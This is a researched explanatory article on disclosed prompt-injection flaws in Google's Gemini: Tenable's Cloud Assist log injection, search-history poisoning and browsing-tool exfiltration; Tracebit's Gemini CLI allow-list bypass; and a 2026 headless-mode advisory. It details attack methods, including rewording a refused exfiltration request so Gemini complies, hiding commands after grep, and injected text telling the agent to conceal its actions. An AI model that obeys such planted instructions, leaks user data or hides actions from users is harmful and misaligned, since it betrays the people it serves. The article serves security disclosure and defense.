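# The "Gemini Trifecta" and Other Security Flaws Reported in Google's Gemini in 2025

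## How hidden instructions reach Gemini, and how Google handles reports of them

On 30 September 2025, the security company Tenable disclosed three flaws in Gemini, Google's family of AI models and assistants. Outsiders could use them to plant instructions in material that Gemini reads and extract a user's private data. Tenable's *The Trifecta* locates the flaws in Gemini Cloud Assist, the search personalization model and the browsing tool. Google has since fixed all three.

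All three rest on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. When someone asks Gemini to summarize an email, the software around the model combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into one text, which the model processes as a single sequence. Labels can mark where the email begins and ends, and the model can be trained to give weight to them, but nothing guarantees that a sentence inside the email will affect the output differently from one the user typed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats this failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data as a property of the architecture rather than a bug that one vendor can patch.

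In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant, such as a request to ignore all earlier instructions. In indirect prompt injection, which appeared in 2023, the attacker places instructions in a web page, an email, a shared file or a log, and the assistant reads them while handling the victim's ordinary request. One such page can reach everyone whose assistant retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker. The victim may see nothing odd, because the text can match the color of its background or consist of Unicode characters that a model processes but a screen does not display. Images and audio can also carry instructions.

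### Why the comparison with SQL injection falls short

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into its queries. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then make the database run it. Brodt and colleagues accept part of the analogy, agreeing that both attacks work because a system mixes commands with data.

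Brodt and colleagues reject the rest of the comparison with SQL injection because the consequences differ. An SQL injection ordinarily stays within the database, where it steals or corrupts records, and the same input produces the same result every time. A prompt injection can affect anything the application around the model has permission to access, and its result can vary between runs. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has called prompt injection "dangerously misunderstood".

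The remedy also differs, which is probably the more important difference for Gemini. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. Language models have no second channel for data. Brodt and colleagues warn that the SQL analogy encourages people to think a sufficiently accurate filter will solve the problem. But a filter has to recognize bad intent in ordinary language, which an attacker can reword indefinitely.

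They propose treating these attacks as a kind of malware, "promptware", that moves through up to seven stages, from getting into the model's input to the final theft or damage. They reviewed thirty-six studies and incidents, of which at least twenty-one passed through four or more stages according to the abstract, or at least fifteen according to the introduction. The early cases stopped at a manipulated answer, while later ones persisted and spread.

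### Getting in and getting out

In a hypothetical example, Ana asks an assistant with access to her mailbox to compare quotes that three plumbers have emailed her. One plumber is a fraudster. Below his price, in white text on a white background, he has written an instruction to find her latest bank statement and add the balance to the end of a web address on a server he owns. Getting this instruction into the text the model reads, in this case by email, is called infiltration. If the assistant then opens the address, or displays an image that loads from it, the fraudster's server records the request with the balance in it, which is called exfiltration. The attack needs both steps. If the assistant can't send anything out, Ana may get a strange summary, but her balance stays private.

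The example also shows why the same weakness was a curiosity in early chatbots but is a security problem in Gemini. Early chatbots had no access to a user's email, so they could not leak a bank statement from it. Tool calls, which are requests by the model to software that acts for it, give an attacker a way to send data out and do other damage. Brodt and colleagues cite demonstrations in which injected prompts streamed video of a user, and others in which they ran code on a machine because the application had access to a command shell. Memory makes an attack last longer. Gemini saves facts about a user from one conversation to the next, and an instruction that gets into such a store can take effect again long after the user has deleted the original email.

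None of this necessarily requires a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Brodt and colleagues point out that injection alone may be enough when the planted instruction is something the model would do anyway. Looking up a statement and opening a web address are both routine tasks.

### Google's five layers

*Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, dated 13 June 2025, describes Google's defenses for the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, Docs and Calendar. It does not cover Cloud Assist, where Tenable found one of the flaws, or the Gemini CLI coding tool.

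In addition to the five layers, Google trained Gemini 2.5 itself on examples of attacks so that it would more often ignore planted instructions. Google calls this model hardening. It also runs automated attacks against Gemini to find weaknesses, because searching by hand is too slow (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The first added layer is a set of content classifiers, separate models that screen emails and files for signs of prompt injection. If all the material looks malicious, the system blocks the answer. If only some of it does, the system drops that part and answers from the rest, so Ana would get a comparison of two plumbers. Google built the classifiers partly from attacks that outside researchers had reported, and was still rolling them out in June 2025. In the post, Google also states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure how many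 injections the classifiers catch.

Google calls the next defense security thought reinforcement. The system surrounds the retrieved content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content. The reminders are easy to add and probably help. But they are part of the same stream of text as the attacker's instructions, so they can only make an attack less likely to succeed and can't rule it out.

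The third layer works on the output. Gemini formats its answers in Markdown, a notation that can include links and pictures, and a sanitizer stops it from displaying images hosted elsewhere. That blocks the picture route in Ana's case. Google says it also makes Gemini immune to EchoLeak, an attack that leaked data through an image without the user clicking on anything. The system checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspect addresses with the words "suspicious link removed". This presumably works less well against a server the attacker has only just set up.

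The fourth layer is user confirmation. Gemini asks the user to approve certain sensitive actions, such as deleting calendar events, before it takes them. This protection depends on Google having classed the action as sensitive and on the user reading the question. Finally, when a defense has stopped something, the user sees a notice with a link to a help page. The notice doesn't block anything itself, but it may make the user more wary of the next suspicious file.

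These layers fail in different ways, which is the main argument for having several. Classifiers and reminders depend on a model's judgment, while the image rule applies however persuasive the hidden text is. Gavish (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, classing user confirmation and URL sanitization as "deterministic" defenses. Google can change these with a configuration update, whereas changing model-based defenses requires retraining or new prompts. Google tests a defense by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with the defense on and then off. Gavish reports that hardening has lowered the success rate of attacks, but neither Gavish nor the June 2025 post gives a figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer contributes.

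Google does not claim to have solved indirect prompt injection. Gavish, who works on its generative AI security team, writes that it is "not the kind of technical problem" one solves and moves on from. Early in 2025 the company had already said that it expected no single "silver bullet", and that the best hope was a combination of automated testing, monitoring, heuristic defenses and standard security engineering. Willison agreed that there was no silver bullet but doubted that heuristic defenses would be enough to deploy such systems responsibly. Making attacks harder is a sensible goal against spam, where a few messages getting through does little harm, but it is a much weaker assurance when one successful message can empty a mailbox.

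### Three principles for agents

On 6 October 2025, six days after Tenable's disclosure, Google published principles for agents, AI systems that take actions on their own toward a goal the user has set. The principles concern the design of the whole system more than the filtering of text. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that every agent needs well-defined human controllers, careful limits on what it can do, and plans and actions that people can observe.

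Under the first principle, Ana's assistant should treat her as the person it acts for and give no authority to a plumber's email. The second would stop it from opening arbitrary web addresses while it compares quotes, since the task does not require that. Under the third, Ana or an administrator could see afterwards that it had looked up a bank statement, and ask why. Limiting the assistant's powers protects most against injection, because the limits still hold when hidden instructions fool the model. It also reduces usefulness the most, since people want an agent because it can do many things without asking.

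The principles do not specify how to build any of this. They go back to a Google paper from that June by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Willison (2025) notes that the paper calls itself an "aspirational framework".

### Paying outsiders to find the flaws

In the same October announcement, Google launched a vulnerability reward program (VRP) for AI, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Google already paid for such reports, and researchers had earned over $430,000 from AI reports by October 2025. Google (2023) had published criteria for AI bugs, and AI-related abuse issues went to its Abuse VRP, a program for product features that can cause unexpected damage when misused. However, TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two of Google's security engineering managers conceding that "the scope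 of AI rewards wasn't always clear".

The new program counts a flaw as an AI issue if interaction with a generative AI system is integral to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The most serious of the eight categories is rogue actions, which are attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. Sensitive data exfiltration covers leaks that the user did not approve, which would include the leak of Ana's bank balance. Phishing enablement applies only if the attacker gets HTML code to persist on a Google-branded site where other users will see it, there is no warning that the content is user-generated, and the result is convincing. The remaining categories include theft of a model's parameters and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which would seem to cover attacks on memory.

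Google's payment for a report depends on both the flaw and the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top base reward of $20,000 for rogue actions in flagship products, which are Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. Google pays up to $15,000 for rogue actions in the standard tier, which includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. For data exfiltration, it pays up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in other products. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000.

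Google pays no bounties for jailbreaks, direct prompt injection or alignment issues. It treats these as content problems and wants users to report them through the product's feedback button, which records the model version and context that its safety teams need. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that "prompt injections" were out of scope, which is too broad, because some indirect injections qualify. Google's examples of qualifying bugs, as given in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The boundary makes sense if the test is who gets hurt, since a user who gets Gemini to say something rude in their own chat has not broken into anyone's account.

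Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, $390,000 of it through the new program, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. That leaves $500,000 for the earlier part of the year, more than the $430,000 Google gave in October as its total to date, so the two figures must have been calculated differently. AI accounted for about a twentieth of Google's bounty spending. An invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Gavish writes that Google adds reports from the program to an internal catalog of attacks, then generates variants of them to retrain and test its defenses.

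The bounty changes that made news in 2026 affected Google's other programs. Google raised some Android rewards and cut the standard amounts for Chrome. SecurityWeek reported that for Chrome bugs, Google now prefers a short proof that the bug exists to the long write-ups that AI has made effortless. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under its open-source program until further notice, blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and is sending researchers to its other programs in the meantime. The AI VRP is still open, and *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the program also accepts reports of flaws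 in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products.

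## Tenable's three flaws in Cloud Assist, search personalization and browsing

Tenable reported the three flaws to Google between December 2024 and April 2025, months before Google had a separate reward program for AI. Liv Matan, a senior security researcher at Tenable, found the first in Gemini Cloud Assist. Tenable published the Cloud Assist flaw in March and the search flaw in July, then presented all three in a joint September report as parts of one kind of attack. The Cloud Assist and search flaws allowed an attacker to insert text into Gemini's input, while the browsing flaw allowed a user's data to be sent to the attacker.

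Tenable sells products for securing cloud and AI systems and promotes them at the end of the report, which is a reason to be careful with its larger claims, such as having found a new class of attack. This commercial interest matters less for its description of how the flaws worked, since Google paid for all three reports and changed its products in response.

### A phishing link in a log summary

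Cloud Assist helps people who run software on Google Cloud. Among other things, it explains logs, the records a service keeps of requests and errors. Google's Log Explorer has a button for this labeled "Explain this log entry". Tenable noticed that Gemini used the raw text of the entries, not just metadata.

Some of that text comes from outsiders. A web request can carry a User-Agent header, which normally identifies the visitor's browser but can contain anything the sender chooses. Tenable set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that Google hosts and that runs when a request arrives. It then sent the function a request with an injection in the User-Agent header, and Google Cloud copied the header into the log. The attacker didn't need an account or password, only a service that was reachable from the internet.

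Tenable began the injected text with punctuation that closed the header field, so the rest seemed to be outside the log record. Unlike in SQL injection, the punctuation only had to make the model more likely to treat the text as an instruction.

When the simulated victim asked for an explanation of the entry, Gemini's summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page. In Tenable's video, the attacker obtains the victim's credentials. The interface collapsed the injected text, so the victim would have had to open a panel called "Additional prompt details" to see it. Even without the button, Gemini could fetch the poisoned entry if the victim asked about the latest function execution or why an app was failing for some users.

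The victim therefore had to ask about the logs, which is routine, and then fall for the link. The second step is ordinary phishing, except that the link arrives in a summary from the victim's own cloud provider instead of an email from a stranger. Tenable lists ten Google Cloud services through which an attacker's text could enter the logs, and says an attacker could "spray" the same request at every public service on the platform.

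### What Tenable inferred about cloud data

Tenable also describes a more serious attack, in which the planted text tells Gemini to list a company's public cloud assets, or look for errors in its access permissions, and put the results in a link. Tenable writes that this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query assets through the Cloud Asset API, an interface for looking up a customer's resources, but it did not demonstrate the attack. The victim would presumably still have to click the link before any data leaked.

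SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) lists phishing links and queries of sensitive assets together as things the injected text could trigger. Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), also mentions unauthorized actions and "elevated access" through Gemini's integrations, but its steps for reproducing the flaw show only a user being misled.

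Later work makes the scenario more plausible but doesn't confirm it. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted 32 malicious instructions in cloud logs and similar records and asked eight models to investigate each one five times. The models had tools for running commands, but the test software intercepted the commands they issued. Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the planted command word for word in 53.8% of trials when its standing instructions allowed it to fix problems. The rate fell to 1.9% when those instructions told it to report its findings and not carry out fixes. Shah also saw Gemini identify a planted command as suspicious, remove the address the data would be sent to, and still try to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

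So a Gemini model could certainly follow instructions in a log. But Shah tested the model in a purpose-built setup that gave it broad powers, and Cloud Assist may have had much narrower ones.

### Whether log injection was a new class of attack

Tenable calls the Cloud Assist flaw "a new attack class in the cloud and in general". Matan (2025) made nearly the same claim in *Read Between The Logs*, a conference talk on 1 July. Matan had also examined Microsoft's Azure Copilot and judged that it did not yet seem mature enough to be susceptible.

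*PIPE* (Thacker, 2023), a guide to prompt injection for engineers, described the general idea two years before Tenable's findings. It gave application error logs as an example of outside input that could carry an injection, and warned that a system able to make outbound requests could leak private data, which is roughly what the browsing flaw did. The guide listed these routes in a checklist and did not demonstrate them against a particular product. Log injection without any AI is older than the guide, as attackers have long put false entries in logs to hide what they did or confuse investigators.

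In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, also published in 2025, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked AI agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. They sent requests that caused errors and hid a false explanation in the resulting records, for example that the fix was to install an older version of a database program with a known security hole. An agent that accepted this diagnosis would open the system to attack. The hidden text is harder to spot than an order to do something else because it offers a plausible wrong answer to the agent's existing task. The researchers described their work as the first security analysis of such agents.

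LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* planted instructions in User-Agent headers and the username fields of failed logins. In its tests, language models summarizing the logs followed these instructions and replaced the attacker's network address with a false one, without mentioning the change.

Tenable's advisory came out in March 2025, before either of these, and concerned a working product from a major cloud provider, so it has a good claim to being an early demonstration. "New attack class" is too strong, though, because Thacker had described the route in 2023. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, more modestly treat injection through logs as a distinct subclass of indirect prompt injection. They argue that it is distinct because systems record hostile traffic by design, so delivery takes the attacker no effort.

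### Search history as a way in

The second flaw was in a feature that was three weeks old when Tenable reported the flaw. Citron (2025), in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps*, announced on 13 March that an experimental version of Gemini could use a person's Search history to tailor its answers. Someone who had searched for hiking boots might get different holiday suggestions from someone who had searched for museums. The feature needed the user's explicit permission (Android Authority, 2025), so the flaw did not expose everyone who used Gemini.

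Gemini treated the search history as a record of what the user had typed, but a website could add to it. Tenable built a page with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, that began opening a Google search for a query Tenable had chosen and cancelled the navigation a fraction of a second later. By then Google had recorded the search, but the visitor was still on the original page, and the script could repeat the process with another query.

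Gemini did not process searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so Tenable split its instructions across several queries. One told Gemini to follow what came next, another defined a nonsense word to mean the user's saved information, and another told Gemini to answer a greeting with a link that had the nonsense word in its address. Gemini combined the instructions when it read the search history. Tenable also repeated the queries many times, which made the attack more reliable against users who already had long search histories.

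The attack took effect when the victim next used Gemini with personalization. In the demonstration, the victim typed "Hello", and Gemini replied with a "Click here" link whose address contained the saved information, which could include the person's name, location, preferences and past activities. The attacker received the data only if the victim clicked the link. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* also reports this condition. A link is a slightly odd reply to a greeting, and some people would ignore it, but an attacker could presumably choose a more natural trigger and a better label.

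In 2013, Xing, Meng and colleagues had already planted searches in victims' histories, using an invisible frame inside a web page to push chosen sites up their search results (*Take This Personally*). When they planted terms related to a page already among the first ten results, its ranking improved in 371 of 846 cases. Tenable found that frames no longer worked, because Google seemed to record only searches that took over the whole browser tab, so Tenable needed the cancelled redirect.

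In 2013, a false search could change the order of some results because a ranking algorithm treated it as evidence of the user's interests. When a language model reads the search history, a false search can contain instructions, and the model has access to other facts about the user. Xing and colleagues had warned that only the service personalizing the results, not the browser, could prevent this kind of attack.

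### Browsing as a way out

Tenable found that Google already had defenses against data leaks through displayed images and links. Gemini also sent links through a google.com address and cut off some suspicious output. In the search demonstration, a clickable link could still get through, but the victim had to click it. Tenable then looked for a way to leak data that did not depend on Gemini's answer, and found one in the browsing tool, which fetches live web pages so that Gemini can summarize them.

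The data travels in the web address itself, as Ana's bank balance did in the plumbing example. If Gemini fetches an address on the attacker's server that ends with the user's name and city, the server receives both, whatever the page contains.

Defenses aimed at displayed links and images could not stop this because the data had left before Gemini had anything to display. Tenable's advisory, *Gemini Browsing Tool*, adds that the tool did not sufficiently check a request's destination or purpose, and that Gemini did not ask the user for confirmation.

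Tenable first told Gemini in plain terms to send the user's saved information to an outside website. Gemini refused, apparently because it detected that the request was suspicious. The researchers then found the format of Gemini's internal browsing call in "Show thinking", a feature that displays the model's intermediate reasoning and actions. The call had one field for the address and another for what to do with the page.

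They rewrote their request in that format. They first told Gemini to take note of the user's saved information, a step Tenable calls crucial. They then gave it a browsing call with a placeholder in the address and a harmless instruction to summarize the page, and told it to fill in the placeholder. Gemini did so and made the call, and Tenable's server recorded the mock victim's data.

Tenable does not explain exactly why the second version worked. It probably looked like a routine step in a task, while the first looked like a request to give away secrets. If so, Gemini refused the first version because of its wording, and rewording it was enough to get around the refusal. "Show thinking" helps users check what Gemini is doing, but here it also helped the researchers work out how to phrase the attack.

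### Joining the two halves

To exploit the browsing flaw, an attacker needed a way to get instructions to Gemini, and the search flaw needed a click. Used together, the search flaw would have delivered the instructions and the browsing flaw would have removed the need for a click. Suppose Ana has turned on personalization and visits a page that plants searches in her history. Days later she asks Gemini to suggest a restaurant. Gemini reads her history, finds an instruction to look up a page, and fetches an address that includes her saved information. The attacker's server records the information, while Ana sees only a list of restaurants.

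Tenable calls this combination "a reliable attack path from infiltration to exfiltration", but its written account gives the steps for each half separately. The search demonstration ends with a link, and the browsing test starts from a prompt that Gemini has already received. An attacker would also have had to fit the browsing instructions into short queries. That was probably manageable, given how Tenable had split the earlier instructions, but the published steps do not show how often the whole sequence would succeed. The Cloud Assist flaw fits the combination less well, because nothing in Tenable's account suggests that Cloud Assist could use the browsing tool or read anyone's saved information.

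### What Google changed

For Cloud Assist, Google stopped making links in log summaries clickable, so the user now sees the full address as plain text. This blocks the method Tenable had proposed for sending out stolen cloud data. It also makes phishing more difficult, since the victim would have to copy a visible address into a browser. The fix does not keep an attacker's text out of the log or stop Gemini from reading it.

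That still matters without links, because an attacker may only want the summary to be wrong. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on synthetic attack logs. When they inserted text that imitated the end of a log entry and added a harmless verdict, the model omitted or played down the attack in 96% of summaries without defenses. The rate was still 38% when they restricted the model to prewritten forms of answer. An order to ignore previous instructions worked in only 7% of summaries without defenses. Tenable's trick of closing the header field is of the more successful type, but these figures come from a different model and don't measure its success rate against Cloud Assist.

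Filtering the logs before the model reads them may not reliably catch planted instructions. In Shah's tests, Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens text for prompt injection, detected none of the 32 planted instructions. It detected the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log text. Google told Shah that bypasses of its safety guardrails, regardless of severity, were outside the scope of its reward program.

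Google fixed the search flaw by rolling back the vulnerable personalization model. It also said it was continuing to harden the personalization features and cited its layered defenses. Neither the September report nor Tenable's advisory, *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025), mentions any change to how Google records searches, so a website may still be able to add to a visitor's history. Google now offers a successor called Personal Intelligence, which can draw on data from Search services if the user has the Web & App Activity setting on, according to Google's help page. The new feature therefore needs to withstand the same kind of input, though this does not mean the old attack works against it.

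Tenable's one-sentence description of the browsing fix is that Google "now prevents exfiltration from browsing in indirect prompt injections". The restriction to indirect injections makes sense, since users who type such a request themselves are sending their own data. But the description leaves unclear how Gemini tells indirect injections from users' own requests, and whether the block is a fixed rule or another judgment by the model.

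The advisories give the following dates and severity ratings:

| Flaw | Reported to Google | Reward | Fixed | Tenable's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud Assist | 19 December 2024 | 6 February 2025 | 5 March 2025 | Medium |
| Search personalization | 4 April 2025 | 10 April 2025 | By 25 July 2025 | Medium |
| Browsing tool | 16 April 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 18 June 2025 | High |

Tenable does not disclose the amounts Google paid. Google classed both the search and browsing flaws as an "Abuse Risk". It paid for the search report within a week but took up to sixteen weeks to fix the flaw. Tenable had planned to publish at the start of July. Google asked for 48 more hours, and later for a delay until 25 July because it was still actively working on the fix. Tenable agreed both times. Google fixed the browsing flaw faster, and Tenable confirmed that the attack no longer worked the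 day after Google announced the fix.

There is no sign that anyone used the flaws against real people. Tenable used mock victims, and neither its reports nor SecurityWeek's article describes a real attack. But attacks could have gone unnoticed, at least through the browsing flaw, because victims would have had little reason to suspect anything. Google's own records would be better evidence, but Tenable's account of Google's response does not say whether Google searched them. Users did not have to install or change anything to get the fixes, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Tenable exposes Gemini Trifecta flaws risking user data theft* (2025). Tenable advised security teams to check logs and search histories for planted text and to watch for unusual outbound requests by AI tools.

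## The Gemini CLI flaw that ran commands without the user's knowledge

A flaw in Gemini CLI let an attacker run commands on the user's own computer, whereas the flaws Tenable reported exposed data that Google held about the user. Google fixed the Gemini CLI flaw two months before Tenable's joint report. Gemini CLI is a coding agent that developers use from the command line. It reads a project's files, answers questions about them, edits code and runs shell commands. These commands can do almost anything the developer's own commands could, including deleting files and sending data over the internet.

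The security company Tracebit reported the flaw two days after Google released Gemini CLI. Tracebit showed that if a developer asked the tool to describe an unfamiliar project, an attacker could steal the developer's credentials without them noticing anything odd.

### How the approval step was meant to work

Before Gemini CLI ran a shell command, it displayed the command and asked for permission. The developer could approve it once or allow it for the rest of the session. The second choice put the command on an allow-list, a list of commands that Gemini CLI ran without asking again. Gemini CLI kept this list in memory until the developer closed the program.

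Coding agents run many small commands, and few people would put up with approving each one. An allow-list lets the user approve a command once, but it applies that decision to later commands the user hasn't seen. Its safety therefore depends on how well the software can tell whether a new command matches the approved one.

Gemini CLI also takes guidance from a file called GEMINI.md, which developers can add to a project to tell the model in ordinary language how to work on their code. Because some instructions in a project's files are legitimate, hostile ones are harder to rule out.

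### Tracebit's attack, in order

Tracebit built a project containing a harmless Python script and a README, the file that conventionally introduces a project, which Gemini was very likely to read. Tracebit filled the README with the GNU General Public License, a long standard text that an experienced programmer recognizes within a few words and stops reading. It put instructions inside the license text, and Gemini processed all of it. This was indirect prompt injection using only visible text. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google’s AI coding assistant*, the instructions also told Gemini not to mention them to the user.

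Gemini first asked to run a harmless search of the README for setup instructions, using grep, a standard program for searching text. Many developers would allow grep for the whole session, since the first search often doesn't find what is needed. Tracebit worded the search so that its results would not display the hidden instructions.

The second command also began with grep, but other commands followed it on the same line. A shell allows this when a character such as a semicolon separates the commands. Gemini CLI identified grep as the line's "root" command, found it on the allow-list, and ran the whole line without asking the user. The rest of the line collected the user's environment variables, which are settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts, and sent them to a remote server. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these variables. Tracebit notes that the same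 method could have deleted files or given an attacker continuing access to the machine.

Gemini CLI showed users the commands it ran, even approved ones. Tracebit hid the harmful part of its command by putting a lot of blank space between it and the search. As long as the search returned some output, the interface showed only the search. In the demonstration, the user had typed only two messages by the time the data had been sent out.

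Tracebit describes the result as likely but not certain, and does not give a success rate. The attack required the user to open a stranger's code with Gemini CLI and allow grep for the session. Reasons to open such code are common enough, and Tracebit gives the examples of reviewing an open-source library or a job candidate's coding exercise.

### Which of the three weaknesses engineers could fix

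Tracebit blames a combination of prompt injection, poor validation of commands and a misleading display. The silent version of the attack needed all three. Gemini would not have issued the commands without the injection, and sound validation would have made it ask the user before running the program that sent the data. The display problem mattered less to the theft itself, because a user who saw the full command would have seen it too late to prevent anything, though they could still have changed their passwords.

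Ordinary software engineering can fix the validation and the display without a better language model. The program has to split a line the way the shell does, check every command in it, and show the user the whole line. Google fixed both in version 0.1.14, where the same injection produces a fully visible command and a request to approve the additional programs. Gemini may still follow injected instructions in a README, and the user then has to notice that the proposed command is harmful.

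Tracebit also investigated OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both parsed commands more carefully, and their models seemed to resist the injection better. This suggests that Google could have avoided the flaw, but it is one company's observation from July 2025 about one attack. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* covers a weakness common to all four tools.

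*From Prompt to Exploit* (Tokarev, 2025) describes a related gap that the security company Cyera found in how Gemini CLI checks commands. Shells let a user nest one command inside another using either of two notations. Gemini CLI blocked only one, so an injected instruction could use the other to run a forbidden command. Cyera started with 6,115 warnings from an automated code scanner, had a language model narrow them to 12, and confirmed two real flaws, including this one. The other flaw let a maliciously named file run commands when the user installed an add-on for a code editor, without any prompt injection. Google fixed both.

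Other companies' agents have the same problem. Adversa AI, another security company, got past the command filters of 10 out of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI now splits chained commands, checks each part, and blocks the whole line if any part is not allowed. It still matches commands by how they begin, so a developer who allows the version-control program git allows everything git can do. Gemini CLI also asks for confirmation when a command redirects its input or output, for example into a file, even if a rule allows the command, according to Google's *Policy engine*.

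### How Google's rating changed

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. On 27 June, Tracebit reported a flaw that let a stranger run commands on a developer's machine. Google rated the flaw P2/S4 the same day, meaning middling priority (P2) and the lowest possible severity (S4). Both scales run from 0, the most serious, to 4.

On 23 July, Google raised the rating to P1/S1 and escalated the report to the product team. Version 0.1.14 came out two days later, and Tracebit published its account on 28 July, the date it had agreed with Google. Tracebit does not explain why the rating changed. Google may at first have thought the report described a user approving a command, which would have seemed much less serious. Most of the four-week wait came before the escalation, so the low first rating probably caused more of the delay than the repair did.

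The wait for a fix mattered because Tracebit links to three independent discoveries of at least the validation flaw in the month before it. Tracebit reports no real attacks, but victims would have had trouble recognizing one because the tool's local logs seemed to record what the user typed but not Gemini's answers or tool calls.

### The sandbox that users had to turn on

In response to a draft of Tracebit's report, Google said that its security model was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing". A sandbox limits what a program can read, change or contact. Gemini CLI could run inside one using Docker or Podman, which isolate programs in containers, or Seatbelt, which is built into macOS. Google added that anyone who chose not to use a sandbox saw a persistent warning in red text.

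Tracebit pointed out that the tool ran without a sandbox by default. Someone who had just installed and started it had not chosen to go without one. The red warning did appear during Tracebit's own demonstration, but because it is always on the screen, users can't tell from it which command to worry about. Google's argument would be much stronger if the sandbox had been on by default.

Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* shows that the sandbox is still off by default, as is the newer option to isolate individual tools. Users still have to approve shell commands before they run and can still choose to "always allow" them, though the option to approve a command for all future sessions is hidden unless they enable it. A setting that removes likely secrets from environment variables, the data Tracebit's attack stole, is also off by default.

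Turning on the sandbox would not necessarily have stopped the theft. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the default macOS profile keeps the program from writing outside the project folder but allows broad file reading and network access. This would limit an attack that deletes files but would probably do little against one that reads a few variables and sends them to a server. Stricter profiles and containers offer more protection but can interfere with legitimate work.

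Google has since added folder trust, which prompts the user to confirm that they trust a project before Gemini CLI loads its settings. If the user says no, Gemini CLI prompts them before every tool call, even if they have allowed the tool elsewhere. That prompt would have interrupted Tracebit's second command. The configuration page in Google's documentation lists folder trust as on by default, but Google's *Trusted Folders* describes it as off.

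### The 2026 advisory on automated builds

On 24 April 2026, Google published a security advisory for Gemini CLI with a score of 10.0, the maximum on the standard vulnerability severity scale. It concerned headless mode, which runs the tool without a person at the keyboard. Developers use this mode in continuous integration, where a server automatically tests or reviews each proposed code change. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two flaws.

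Elad Meged of Novee Security found the flaw that did not need prompt injection. In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded the settings and environment variables there. On a public project, that folder can contain changes submitted by strangers, so an attacker could submit malicious settings that made the server run their code.

The other flaw did involve prompt injection. In headless mode nobody is present to approve tool calls, so some projects ran Gemini CLI with an option called "yolo", which approves them all. These projects relied on an allow-list to restrict the commands, but yolo mode ignored the list's detailed entries. A project that listed only echo, a command that prints text, was therefore permitting any command.

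Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found this flaw in Google's projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Google had set up a Gemini agent to read and label new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can post. As Lisichkin explains in *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026), Pillar planted instructions in an issue on one project, and the agent copied credentials into the issue's public text. Pillar erased the credentials and reported the leak.

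The project that contains Gemini CLI itself was a more valuable target. Google had kept an access token out of the agent's environment variables, but an earlier step had saved the token in a file that the agent could read. An attacker could use the token to start another automated job that had permission to change the code, and so tamper with the program that Google distributes. Pillar demonstrated the full sequence only in its own copy of the system, after loosening the agent's standing instructions, so it didn't measure how often the injection would have succeeded against Google's version. Lisichkin reports that the model refused researchers who asked for secrets by name, but complied with Pillar's request because the request never mentioned secrets. Tenable had got past Gemini's refusal in the browsing tool in a similar way.

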